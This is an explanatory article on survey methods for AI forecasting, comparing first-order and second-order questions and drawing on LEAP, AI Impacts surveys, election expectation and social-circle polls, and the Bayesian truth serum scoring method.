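# Asking forecasters what others expect about AI: methods and evidence

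## Two kinds of survey question, and why AI forecasts might need the second

Surveys of expert opinion supply much of the evidence about when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Nearly all of them ask respondents for their own forecasts, with questions such as "How likely is it that, by 2030, an AI system will do every office job as well as a skilled professional?" The organisers could also ask "What will the median respondent to this survey say?", meaning the person whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are ranked by size. A researcher might answer 10% to the first question and 30% to the second because she thinks most of her colleagues overestimate the probability.

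A first-order question is about what the respondent personally believes or intends, and a second-order question is about what other people believe, intend or will answer. Economists, psychologists and forecasting researchers have used second-order answers to predict elections and reward honest replies, among other purposes. Second-order questions seem worth trying for AI forecasts because experts on AI disagree widely and nobody can check many of their forecasts for decades.

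### Three things a forecast can be about

Forecasters can predict the outcome itself, the average opinion of the people taking the survey, or the opinion of a named group, such as machine-learning researchers or the US public. The panel is the group whose forecasts the organisers collect, and the reference panel is the group whose answers the panel predicts. When respondents predict the median of their own survey, the panel is its own reference panel.

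Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of question in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, and also had them predict each group's answers. For a reader interested in the AI systems themselves, the first set of answers is the relevant one, because the second consists of predictions about what people believe.

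A question about opinion can be hard to tell apart from a question about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For its latest figures on artificial general intelligence (AGI), reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen. It did not ask when AGI would exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects the panel to take five more years to reach a majority, should answer 2045.

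In an earlier LEAP question, panelists saw three scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and estimated what share of the panel would pick each one as the best match. The experts' figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. To see how much a predicted share can differ from a probability, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it comes, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it; if it does not, she still expects 15% to pick the rapid scenario. The share she should predict is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%, more than double her own probability.

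### How far AI surveys disagree

LEAP's 2026 figures come from a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments on short-run questions. Some of the superforecasters earned the title on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament about geopolitics (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Two other groups expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, gave their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a still earlier median, from volunteers who took part in its previous yearly survey. The oldest figures in the table are from the research group AI Impacts, which in 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at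 leading AI venues.

| Respondents | Date of survey | Event | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project volunteers | 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
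| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The LEAP dates are conditional on the panel coming to agree before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without this condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and by 2065, the experts' 75% year, it is roughly 60%. The even-odds date therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

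Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of respondents. The cleanest evidence comes from asking several groups the same question in the same words. LEAP did this with a question based on the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task an AI model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled human would need. LEAP asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

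Comparisons across surveys are harder to interpret. The AI safety leaders' 2033 is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, but the events differ, and each definition is stricter in some ways. The leaders' definition includes physical work, which several of them said had pushed their dates later. LEAP's excludes physical work but requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every remaining occupation, and a majority of panelists to acknowledge that it does. Selection surely explains part of the gap, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to make a career of AI safety.

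The same caution applies to estimates of risk. The median safety leader put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe in that survey means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Humanity could be disempowered without anyone dying, and one safety leader who thought disempowerment quite likely put the chance of extinction below 10%.

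Wording is the next source of disagreement, and AI Impacts has the best evidence on it because it gave different versions of a question to random subsets of the same population, so differences between the versions cannot come from the choice of people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked one subset when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another the same about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 and 2116, though one would expect nearly the same date because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The question about occupations also came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and lacked an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the change of word may not explain the whole 69-year difference.

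A simpler change of format also had a large effect. Half the respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, and the other half were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's in 17. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered during their careers, and extrapolated from the answers. The median estimate was 19 years, close to the direct forecast for tasks (24 years) and far from the one for occupations (93 years).

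Answers to questions about extinction moved less, but they were inconsistent. The median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. When the question specified that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this result, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that result, so no consistent person could think it the likelier of the two. A third version, limited to the next hundred years, had a median of 5%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers answered "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words, and concludes that they mostly are not concerned about an existential threat. This is compatible with the medians above, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance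 and still worry most about misinformation.

Critics have also questioned who chose to take the AI Impacts survey. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility of an alarmist bias. In *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to such criticism, Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of such machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the headline figure. Grace also mentions a 2024 round whose results were not yet out in October 2025, so the most recent results used here are from 2023.

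The survey's "median date" depends on how it is calculated. Each respondent gave three pairs, each matching a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may differ from the one the middle respondent would name. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and stressed that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Anyone who asks respondents to predict "the survey's answer" therefore has to specify the calculation.

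The choice of group and the wording leave a good deal of disagreement unexplained. In 2025 LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. Although they were on the same panel and read the same question, some may have understood it differently, as the safety leaders did with "disempowerment". But a gap of 51 points looks like a real difference of view.

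### Why scoring cannot settle the matter

People usually settle a real disagreement by waiting to see who was right. Forecasting tournaments do this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best score, on average, when they report the probability they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, a penalty of (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

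If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she expects 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.25. If she is cautious and reports 50%, she also expects 0.25. In general, a person who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when she reports what she believes.

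This works well for AI questions that resolve soon. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. But accuracy on short-run questions may not indicate much about accuracy on long-run ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups did about equally well on the questions for 2025. They roughly agreed about the next year's benchmark results but disagreed about what would follow from them.

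The incentive to report honestly nearly disappears for an event in 2100. Suppose the organisers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% then loses $40 on average, but not until 74 years from now. At an interest rate of 5%, that loss is worth about one dollar today, and she is unlikely to be alive when it comes.

Extinction questions are worse, because the payment rewards the wrong answer. Nobody can collect a payment if humanity dies out, so a forecaster who cares about the money considers only the worlds where it survives. In those worlds *o* is 0 and her penalty is *r*², so her best report is zero whether she believes the risk is 1% or 60%. The scoring rule is therefore not proper for extinction questions, although it is for questions about elections and benchmark results.

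A second-order question has no such delay. The organisers know the median answer as soon as the survey closes, so they can score every prediction of it that week, even when the survey is about the year 2100 or the end of humanity. This scoring rewards knowledge of other people. Whether it also brings out knowledge of AI depends on how respondents form their own opinions and their guesses about one another.

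### The pull of one's own opinion

Those guesses tend to show the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect AGI by 2035 and 60 do not. The 40 guess, on average, that 55% of the group expects it, while the 60 guess, on average, that 30% does. The effect is the 25-point difference between the two guesses. The group as a whole can still be accurate, and in this example its average guess is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%, which is exactly right.

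The effect can also result from sound reasoning. A researcher who knows little about her colleagues has at least one relevant observation, her own opinion, and can sensibly use it when estimating theirs. Several of the methods for using second-order answers rely on this link between people's own views and their estimates of others' views. The link leads to errors when people give their own view too much weight, or when they mostly talk to others who share it, as members of a small research community may.

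In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". But Grace and colleagues did not ask what date respondents thought the typical researcher would give, so we cannot tell from these answers whether respondents were right about the typical researcher's view.

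Second-order answers given as numbers have six uses. The first is to forecast collective outcomes such as elections, where respondents may know how their friends will vote as well as how they will vote themselves. The second is to encourage honesty on matters that no one can verify, by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. The third is to correct a crowd's answer, either by choosing the option that proves more popular than people predicted or by shifting the average forecast away from the average that people expected. The fourth is to reward forecasts about the distant future according to how well they match another panel's median. The fifth is to help decide whom to trust, on the theory that people who predict others' forecasts well may also predict events well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 applied that theory to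 AI. The sixth is to find where researchers in the field misjudge one another, by comparing what they believe with what they think their colleagues believe.

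## Forecasting a collective outcome with expectation and social-circle questions

Researchers have tested questions about other people most thoroughly on elections. In a standard poll, respondents answer a first-order question about whom they intend to vote for. With an expectation question, such as "Who do you think will be elected President in November?", respondents predict the outcome. Because the outcome depends on other people's votes, their prediction is in effect a guess about how those people will vote. A social-circle question requires a more modest guess about the share of their own friends, family and colleagues who will vote for each candidate.

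### Asking voters who will win

Political scientists call the first approach citizen forecasting. In *Citizen Forecasting* (1989), Lewis-Beck and Skalaban examined the eight US presidential elections from 1956 to 1984. A later paper, *Social Networks and Citizen Election Forecasting*, reports that on average 69% of respondents named the right winner, and that the majority was right in six of the eight elections. In *Citizen forecasting* (2011), a sequel about Britain, Lewis-Beck found that most voters there could generally predict the winner too.

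Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, tested whether asking people who they expect to win predicts elections better than asking who they intend to vote for. They compared both answers from the same respondents in the American National Election Studies. Between 1952 and 2008, the majority expected the eventual winner to win in 12 of 15 presidential elections, and intended to vote for the winner in 11. That difference is too small to show which question predicts better, so they turned to 345 state races, with 13,208 respondents in all and an average of 38 per race. The majority's expectation matched the state result in 80.9% of races, and the majority's voting intention matched it in 69.3%. Expectations and intentions favoured different candidates in 76 races, and the candidate most people expected to win won about three quarters of them.

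Rothschild and Wolfers also converted both sets of answers into forecasts of vote share, after correcting for sample size and past bias. The average error was 4.2 percentage points with expectations and 5.6 with intentions. They had estimated the corrections from the same elections they were forecasting, so they held back 2008 as a test. In that year's 34 state races, the average error was 5.6 points with expectations and 6.3 with intentions, a difference that chance could explain.

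Graefe, in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (2014), collected 217 surveys from 1932 to 2012 and found that the majority of respondents had named the right winner in 193 of them, or 89%. He also found that, over the last 100 days before each of seven elections, vote-share forecasts from expectation surveys had 51% less error than polls published on the same day. They had only 6% less error than prediction markets, where traders bet on the result, according to the election-forecasting project PollyVote's page *US 2024 -> Expectations*. The small gap makes sense because traders also act on what they expect to happen, not on how they will vote.

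### How one answer can be worth eleven voters

Rothschild and Wolfers explain the advantage by supposing that each respondent informally polls herself and people she knows, then names the candidate who is ahead. The larger these private polls are, the more steeply the share of people who expect a candidate to win should rise with the candidate's actual vote. From how steeply it rose in the state data, they estimated that one person's expectation carries as much information as the voting intentions of about 11 randomly chosen voters.

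If a candidate has 55% support, a random voter has a 55% chance of intending to vote for her, but a voter who polls herself and ten random others will find the candidate ahead about 63% of the time. In a survey of 100 such voters, the majority's intentions will match the winner about 84% of the time, and the majority's expectations more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 respondents, both figures exceed 99%, so the larger effective sample size from asking about expectations matters most in small surveys.

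Private polls also reach people whom pollsters miss. One of the 2016 polls described below had a cumulative response rate of 4.6%, counting everyone who dropped out between the first invitation and the final questionnaire. If each of 1,000 respondents knows ten voters, the poll collects reports on up to 10,000 people, most of whom would not have answered a poll themselves.

The votes of ten friends provide much less information than those of ten strangers, though, because friends tend to vote alike. Rothschild and Wolfers found that slightly less than half of the variation in how people voted within a race was common to their social circles. Under the standard formula for clustered samples, *m* contacts whose votes have a correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. With ten contacts and a correlation of 0.45, that is 10/5.05, or about two.

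Rothschild and Wolfers suggest that each expectation draws on about 20 like-minded friends, whose votes are as informative as those of 11 random voters. Eleven looks too high, since the formula gives about two for 20 friends as well. An expectation can be as informative as 11 voters only if respondents do more than count their friends' votes. They may correct for their circle's lean, which Rothschild and Wolfers show would remove most of the problem, or they may know something about the race from outside their circle.

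About 71% of respondents expected their own candidate to carry their state. Psychologists have attributed this pattern to wishful thinking, and it resembles the false consensus effect. As with that effect, sound reasoning explains some of it. In a tied race, a voter who polls herself and ten friends will find her candidate ahead if at least five of the ten agree with her, which has a 62% chance of happening. In Rothschild and Wolfers's full model, this kind of reasoning accounts for about half of the gap in expectations between the two parties' supporters. Wishful thinking could account for the rest.

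If a sample contains both sides in the right proportions, their hopes should roughly cancel out. Otherwise, the organisers have to subtract the bias. When Rothschild and Wolfers did this using only Democratic voters' expectations, the average forecast error was 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 for forecasts based on the whole sample's voting intentions. Using only Republican voters' expectations gave a slightly smaller error. These results are impressive for such lopsided samples, but the correction relied on about 300 past races whose results were known.

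### Asking about friends

Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, argue that people know their friends far better than they know the country, which they learn about partly from the media. They asked respondents what percentage of their social contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. Contacts were adults the respondent had communicated with in the past month. Two of their polls, one by the market-research firm GfK and one by the University of Southern California (USC), covered the 2016 US election, and a third covered the 2017 French election. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, repeated the exercise in the Netherlands and Sweden.

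| Election | Respondents | Average error per candidate or party, own intentions | Average error, social circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016 (GfK) | 1,822 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| US 2016 (USC) | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Social-circle answers had the smaller error every time, but the differences in the USC and Dutch polls are slight. In the GfK poll, most of the gain came from minor candidates, whose support the own-intention answers overstated by 4.9 points. Social-circle answers did worse in both US polls on the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which interested most people. The error rose from 0.9 to 4.4 points in one poll and from 3.6 to 6.0 in the other. An average of ordinary French polls also beat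 the social-circle answers in the first round, with an error of 0.8.

The state results were more encouraging. GfK's social-circle answers pointed to the right winner in nine of 11 swing states, compared with five for its own-intention answers. USC's social-circle answers were right in eight and its own-intention answers in seven. In the study, only USC's social-circle answers gave Trump a majority in the Electoral College, the body of state electors that chooses the president.

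In the GfK poll, the standard error for Clinton's share was 1.22 points when respondents were asked about their own intentions and 0.78 points when they were asked about their social circles. An ordinary poll would need about 2.4 times as many respondents to get the smaller error, which is close to the twofold gain that the clustering formula predicts.

Besides increasing the sample size, asking about friends may reduce bias, because people overstate how likely they are to vote but seem franker about their friends. In the first round of the French election, turnout was 75.8%, compared with 89.6% implied by respondents' answers about themselves and 74.7% implied by their answers about their contacts. Friends may also influence one another. Galesic and colleagues followed 1,263 Americans from August until after the election and found that the leanings of a person's social circle helped to predict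 her vote even after controlling for her own stated intention, while her expectation of who would win did not improve the prediction.

The worst miss came in the Netherlands, where the Labour Party fell from 38 seats to nine. It won 5.7% of the vote, but social-circle answers pointed to 14.0% and respondents' own voting intentions to 10.2%. Perhaps respondents assumed that their friends would vote as they had before. If so, the question works badly when many people are changing their minds.

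### Elections that voters failed to foresee

Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck got the 2016 election badly wrong in *Using citizen forecasts we predict that with 362 electoral votes, Hillary Clinton …*. Clinton carried states worth only 232 electoral votes. USC's respondents also gave her the better chance of winning, by 53% to 43%. Galesic and colleagues suspect that media forecasts of a comfortable Clinton victory influenced these respondents. In 2020, Galesic reports, expectation and social-circle questions largely outperformed the polls on the national vote, but the answers for individual states implied a narrow Trump win in the Electoral College, which Joe Biden won. The 2020 poll had too few respondents per state to forecast state results well.

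The 2024 presidential election was a harder test for citizen forecasts than some of the races they had predicted well. NPR Illinois (2024) reports that a citizen forecast predicted J. B. Pritzker's margin in the 2022 race for governor of Illinois better than polls and models did, but nobody expected that race to be close. *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for* (Jackson, 2024) summarises surveys that the political scientists Leiter and Lewis-Beck ran on the presidential race. In late July, as Biden was withdrawing, 54% of respondents expected Trump to win and 32% expected Biden to. A month later, 56% expected Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden, to win. In the last survey, which ended on 2 October, 55% expected Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to. A majority also expected her to win the Electoral College, but Trump won the election.

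Leiter and Lewis-Beck noted that since 1956 no candidate had lost when more than half of respondents expected them to win. But in Rothschild and Wolfers's figures, which leave out undecided respondents and third parties, 55% wrongly expected Richard Nixon to win in 1960, and smaller majorities were wrong in 1980 and 2000.

The 2024 miss was small in terms of vote share. PollyVote converts expectations into votes with the equation *V* = 41.4 + 15.9*E*, where *E* is the fraction of respondents who expect the incumbent party to win and *V* is its percentage of the two-party vote. With Harris's last figures, *E* is 55/97, or 0.567, and *V* is 50.4%. She received 49.2%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. But the equation can only produce figures between 41.4% and 57.3%, and a guess of 50% would have been closer.

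Ordinary polls also did poorly in 2024. According to Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, presidential polls had the right candidate ahead only 63% of the time, their worst result since 1998. Many people who expected Harris to win had presumably seen those polls. Respondents who take their expectations from the same source repeat its errors, and a larger sample does not correct them.

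Another 2024 survey's forecast could not be compared with a result because two of the three candidates it asked about later left the race. In *Lessons Learned*, Thompson-Collart, Cadieux and colleagues asked 1,607 Americans in May and June about the chances of Trump, Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The researchers now recommend asking about parties instead of candidates. Surveys on AI carry the same risk when they ask about a named model or company.

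### Which AI outcomes resemble an election

Asking people how their friends will vote helps predict an election because each friend's vote is a small part of the result. Some AI outcomes also consist of choices that respondents can observe, and for those outcomes the evidence from elections is a reasonable but indirect guide.

Adoption is the closest match because the share of accountants who will use AI every day next year depends on decisions by accountants and their employers, and an accountant can see what her colleagues do. She might also answer more frankly about her colleagues than about herself if she thinks her employer disapproves of using AI. Rothschild and Wolfers proposed using expectation questions to forecast demand for products. Hiring is similar if the respondents are managers and recruiters who know about vacancies beyond their own team.

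Laboratory spending also depends on human choices, but a handful of executives make them. Ordinary respondents cannot see those choices, and even a well-placed respondent's forecast can be wrong if one executive changes their mind. Voters can report whether their friends support a law restricting AI, but legislators decide whether it passes, and they may not follow public opinion.

| AI question | What decides it | Who could usefully report on others |
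|---|---|---|
| How many office workers will use AI daily next year? | Workers' and employers' choices | Office workers |
| How many junior programmers will firms hire next quarter? | Employers' choices | Managers and recruiters |
| How many voters will support a law restricting AI? | Voters' opinions | Voters |
| Will the law pass? | Legislators' votes | Legislators and their staff |
| How much will a laboratory spend on computing? | A few executives' choices | Its staff and suppliers |
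| When will AI be able to do a given task? | Spending, and what the methods can achieve | Insiders, on the spending only |
| Will a training method stop producing gains? | How the method works | Nobody |
| Will AI cause human extinction? | Some human choices, and how future systems behave | Nobody, for the most part |

For the last two questions, respondents can still report what their colleagues think. Suppose 60% of researchers believe that a training method will keep producing gains until 2030. If each respondent reports on ten colleagues, the organisers will be able to estimate that share more precisely, but whether the method keeps producing gains doesn't depend on what researchers believe.

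A larger sample does reduce the part of each researcher's error that is peculiar to her. It does nothing for errors that researchers share because they have read the same papers and watched the same trends. Suppose a typical forecast of some date is off by ten years, which is a variance of 100, and half of that variance is shared. The average of *n* forecasts will then typically be off by √(50 + 50/*n*) years. With 100 forecasters this is 7.1 years, and going from 100 to 1,000 improves it by about 12 days. (Predictions of the average forecast may help to correct for shared information, but that takes a different method.)

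Many AI questions mix the two kinds of outcome, and survey organisers can ask about each separately. LEAP's AGI question, for example, depends on when AGI arrives and on how long the panel then takes to agree that it exists. Asking panelists about their colleagues could improve forecasts of that delay, but not of AGI's arrival.

Even for adoption and hiring, the questions should probably look only a few months ahead. Rothschild and Wolfers gathered a second set of polls from several countries and compared them by how long before the election they were taken. In the last 90 days, expectations identified the winner 83% of the time and intentions 76%. Between 90 and 180 days before the vote, the figures were 74% and 56%, and earlier than that they were 48% and 63%. This reversal may be a fluke, because much of the drop in expectations' accuracy comes from 86 polls about two Australian elections,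 and expectations kept a slight lead in the US polls alone. Still, these results are weak support for asking people to foresee others' choices in 2035.

For AI adoption, social-circle questions also have the practical advantage of directly estimating the share of people who use AI. If respondents report that an average of 35% of their colleagues use AI every day, the organisers can compare that figure with employers' records. A finding that 70% of respondents expect "widespread use" by next year is hard to convert into a number of users, because nobody has the decades of past results needed to estimate an equation like PollyVote's.

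## Encouraging honest answers with the Bayesian truth serum

Questions about friends get around some dishonesty, but an AI survey usually needs experts' own opinions, which they may have reasons to misstate. A researcher at an AI company who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might report 5% because her employer would dislike the higher figure. A campaigner who believes 5% might report 20% to raise the survey's median. An academic might give a middling date for AGI to avoid looking foolish. Anonymity would reassure the researcher and the academic, but it wouldn't stop the campaigner from exaggerating. Most of these questions won't be resolved in time to show who misreported.

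Paying respondents when their answers match other people's would discourage them from reporting unusual opinions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a game in which two players earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because few others will know the species. A researcher with a rare view of AI would likewise earn more by reporting a common one.

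In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the Bayesian truth serum, a method meant to avoid this problem. It rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. A rare opinion can therefore score well if respondents expected it to be even rarer.

### How the scoring works

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula that scores the first answer:

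information score = log(actual share ÷ geometric mean of predicted shares)

The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. For predictions of 10% and 40%, the geometric mean is 20% and the ordinary average is 25%.

Suppose the question is "Will AI be able to do most office jobs by 2035?" and 30 of 100 researchers say yes. Each researcher also predicts the share who will give each answer, and the geometric mean of these predictions is 0.20 for yes and 0.78 for no. The two don't add up to 1 because a geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever predictions differ. With natural logarithms, everyone who said yes scores log(0.30/0.20) = +0.41, and everyone who said no scores log(0.70/0.78) = −0.11. Those who said yes score higher because their answer was more common than the group predicted.

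A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. A researcher who predicted 20% yes and 80% no scores 0.3 × log(0.20/0.30) + 0.7 × log(0.80/0.70) = −0.03. A perfect prediction scores zero, and a prediction of 5% yes scores −0.32. For a respondent who chose option *j*, the full formula is:

score = log(*x*ⱼ/*g*ⱼ) + *α* Σₖ *x*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose option *k*, *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that option, and *p*ₖ is this respondent's own prediction. The organisers choose *α*, the weight on predictions. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set *α* to 1, which makes the scores sum to zero. In the example, the information scores total +4.6 and the prediction scores −4.6. The organisers can therefore pay each respondent a flat fee plus or minus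 their score and know the total cost in advance. They must forbid predictions of 0%, because a single one makes the geometric mean zero and the score infinite.

### Why honesty can pay best

The method relies on the link between people's own views and their estimates of others' views. Suppose every researcher starts out thinking that the share of the field that believes the answer is yes is either 60% or 20%, with equal probability. A researcher who believes yes herself has some evidence for the higher figure, so she now thinks 60% is three times as likely as 20% and expects a share of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A researcher who believes no thinks 20% is twice as likely as 60% and expects a share of about 33%.

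If the share is 60% and everyone is honest, the geometric mean prediction for yes is 0.50^0.6 × 0.33^0.4 = 0.425, and a yes answer scores log(0.60/0.425) = +0.34. If the share is 20%, a yes answer scores −0.59. The researcher who believes yes can expect to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 = +0.11 by answering yes. The same calculation gives the other expected information scores.

| What the researcher believes | Share she expects to say yes | Expected score if she says yes | Expected score if she says no |
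|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | 33% | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both researchers do best by telling the truth. The one who believes yes expects half the field to agree with her, and knows that those who disagree will predict that only a third will say yes. She therefore expects the average prediction to be lower than the true share, which would make her answer surprisingly common. The same reasoning applies to the researcher who believes no.

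Game theorists call this an equilibrium: each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The score rewards sincerity, and a panel of sincere researchers can still be wrong about AI. (A related method uses the same two questions to look for the correct answer, by picking the one that is surprisingly popular.)

### Whether AI experts fit the theory

The calculation assumed a common prior, meaning that the researchers started from the same beliefs and differed only in the evidence they had since seen. If that were true, everyone who gave the same answer would also make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec concede that in practice, predictions vary considerably among people who give the same answer. AI researchers surely start from different beliefs about their field, since some work among enthusiasts at a company and others among sceptics at a university.

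Such differences can give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a sceptic thinks that AI will not do most office jobs by 2035 but believes that the opposite view is more common than her colleagues realise. She expects 70% of them to answer yes but their average prediction of that share to be 50%. She therefore expects a false yes to score log(0.70/0.50) = +0.34 and an honest no to score log(0.30/0.50) = −0.51. Anyone who thinks that disagreement with her view is more common than others realise has the same incentive.

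The incentive also weakens when respondents already know roughly how the group will answer. Suppose the researchers start out thinking that the share who believe yes is either 45% or 35%, perhaps because they have read last year's survey results. A researcher can now infer little about the others from her own view, so those who believe yes and those who believe no make nearly the same prediction. For a researcher who believes yes, the expected gain from honesty falls from 0.30 points to 0.02, or from $30 to $2 at $100 a point. Neither sum would matter much to an employee worried about her career, and Weaver and Prelec say that the payments must outweigh people's reasons to misreport. Larger payments would help, but the organisers have to link each payment to a person's answers, which makes anonymity difficult.

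Another difficulty is that the method needs answers in categories, while most AI forecasts are probabilities or years. The organisers could offer ranges, such as 10% to 20%, but with more ranges, each respondent must make more predictions and fewer people choose each range. With 100 respondents and ten equally popular ranges, between seven and 13 people will typically choose a given range. Even if everyone predicts 10% for it, its score will vary between −0.36 and +0.26 by chance. This noise roughly averages out, but it would make a respondent's score hard to interpret. Lehmann describes a survey in which energy experts chose among seven ranges for future prices. For oil in Australia, forecasts of an 11% to 25% rise scored well, as did forecasts of 51% or more, while forecasts in between lost points. Such scores seem unlikely to encourage anyone to report her real forecast.

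### Small panels and collusion

Prelec's proof also requires a panel large enough that one person's answer hardly affects the totals. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people in which one expects a score of −0.45 if she tells the truth and +0.30 if she lies. The number of people needed depends on their prior beliefs, which the organisers don't know. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, the scores favoured honest answers at every panel size from ten to about 35, so the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026 might have been enough for a yes-or-no question.

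Witkowski and Parkes offer a version that works with three or more people, but only for questions with two possible answers. To score Alice, the organisers take Bob's prediction of how many people will say yes. They move it up if Alice said yes and down by the same amount if she said no, and check how well the adjusted figure predicts Carol's answer. If Alice believes yes, she has evidence that Bob lacked, so she should think his prediction is a little too low. Moving it up should bring it closer to the truth than moving it down, so she gains by answering honestly. Alice also earns a score for her own prediction of Carol's answer, and her total payment is never negative. This version still assumes that participants share a common prior.

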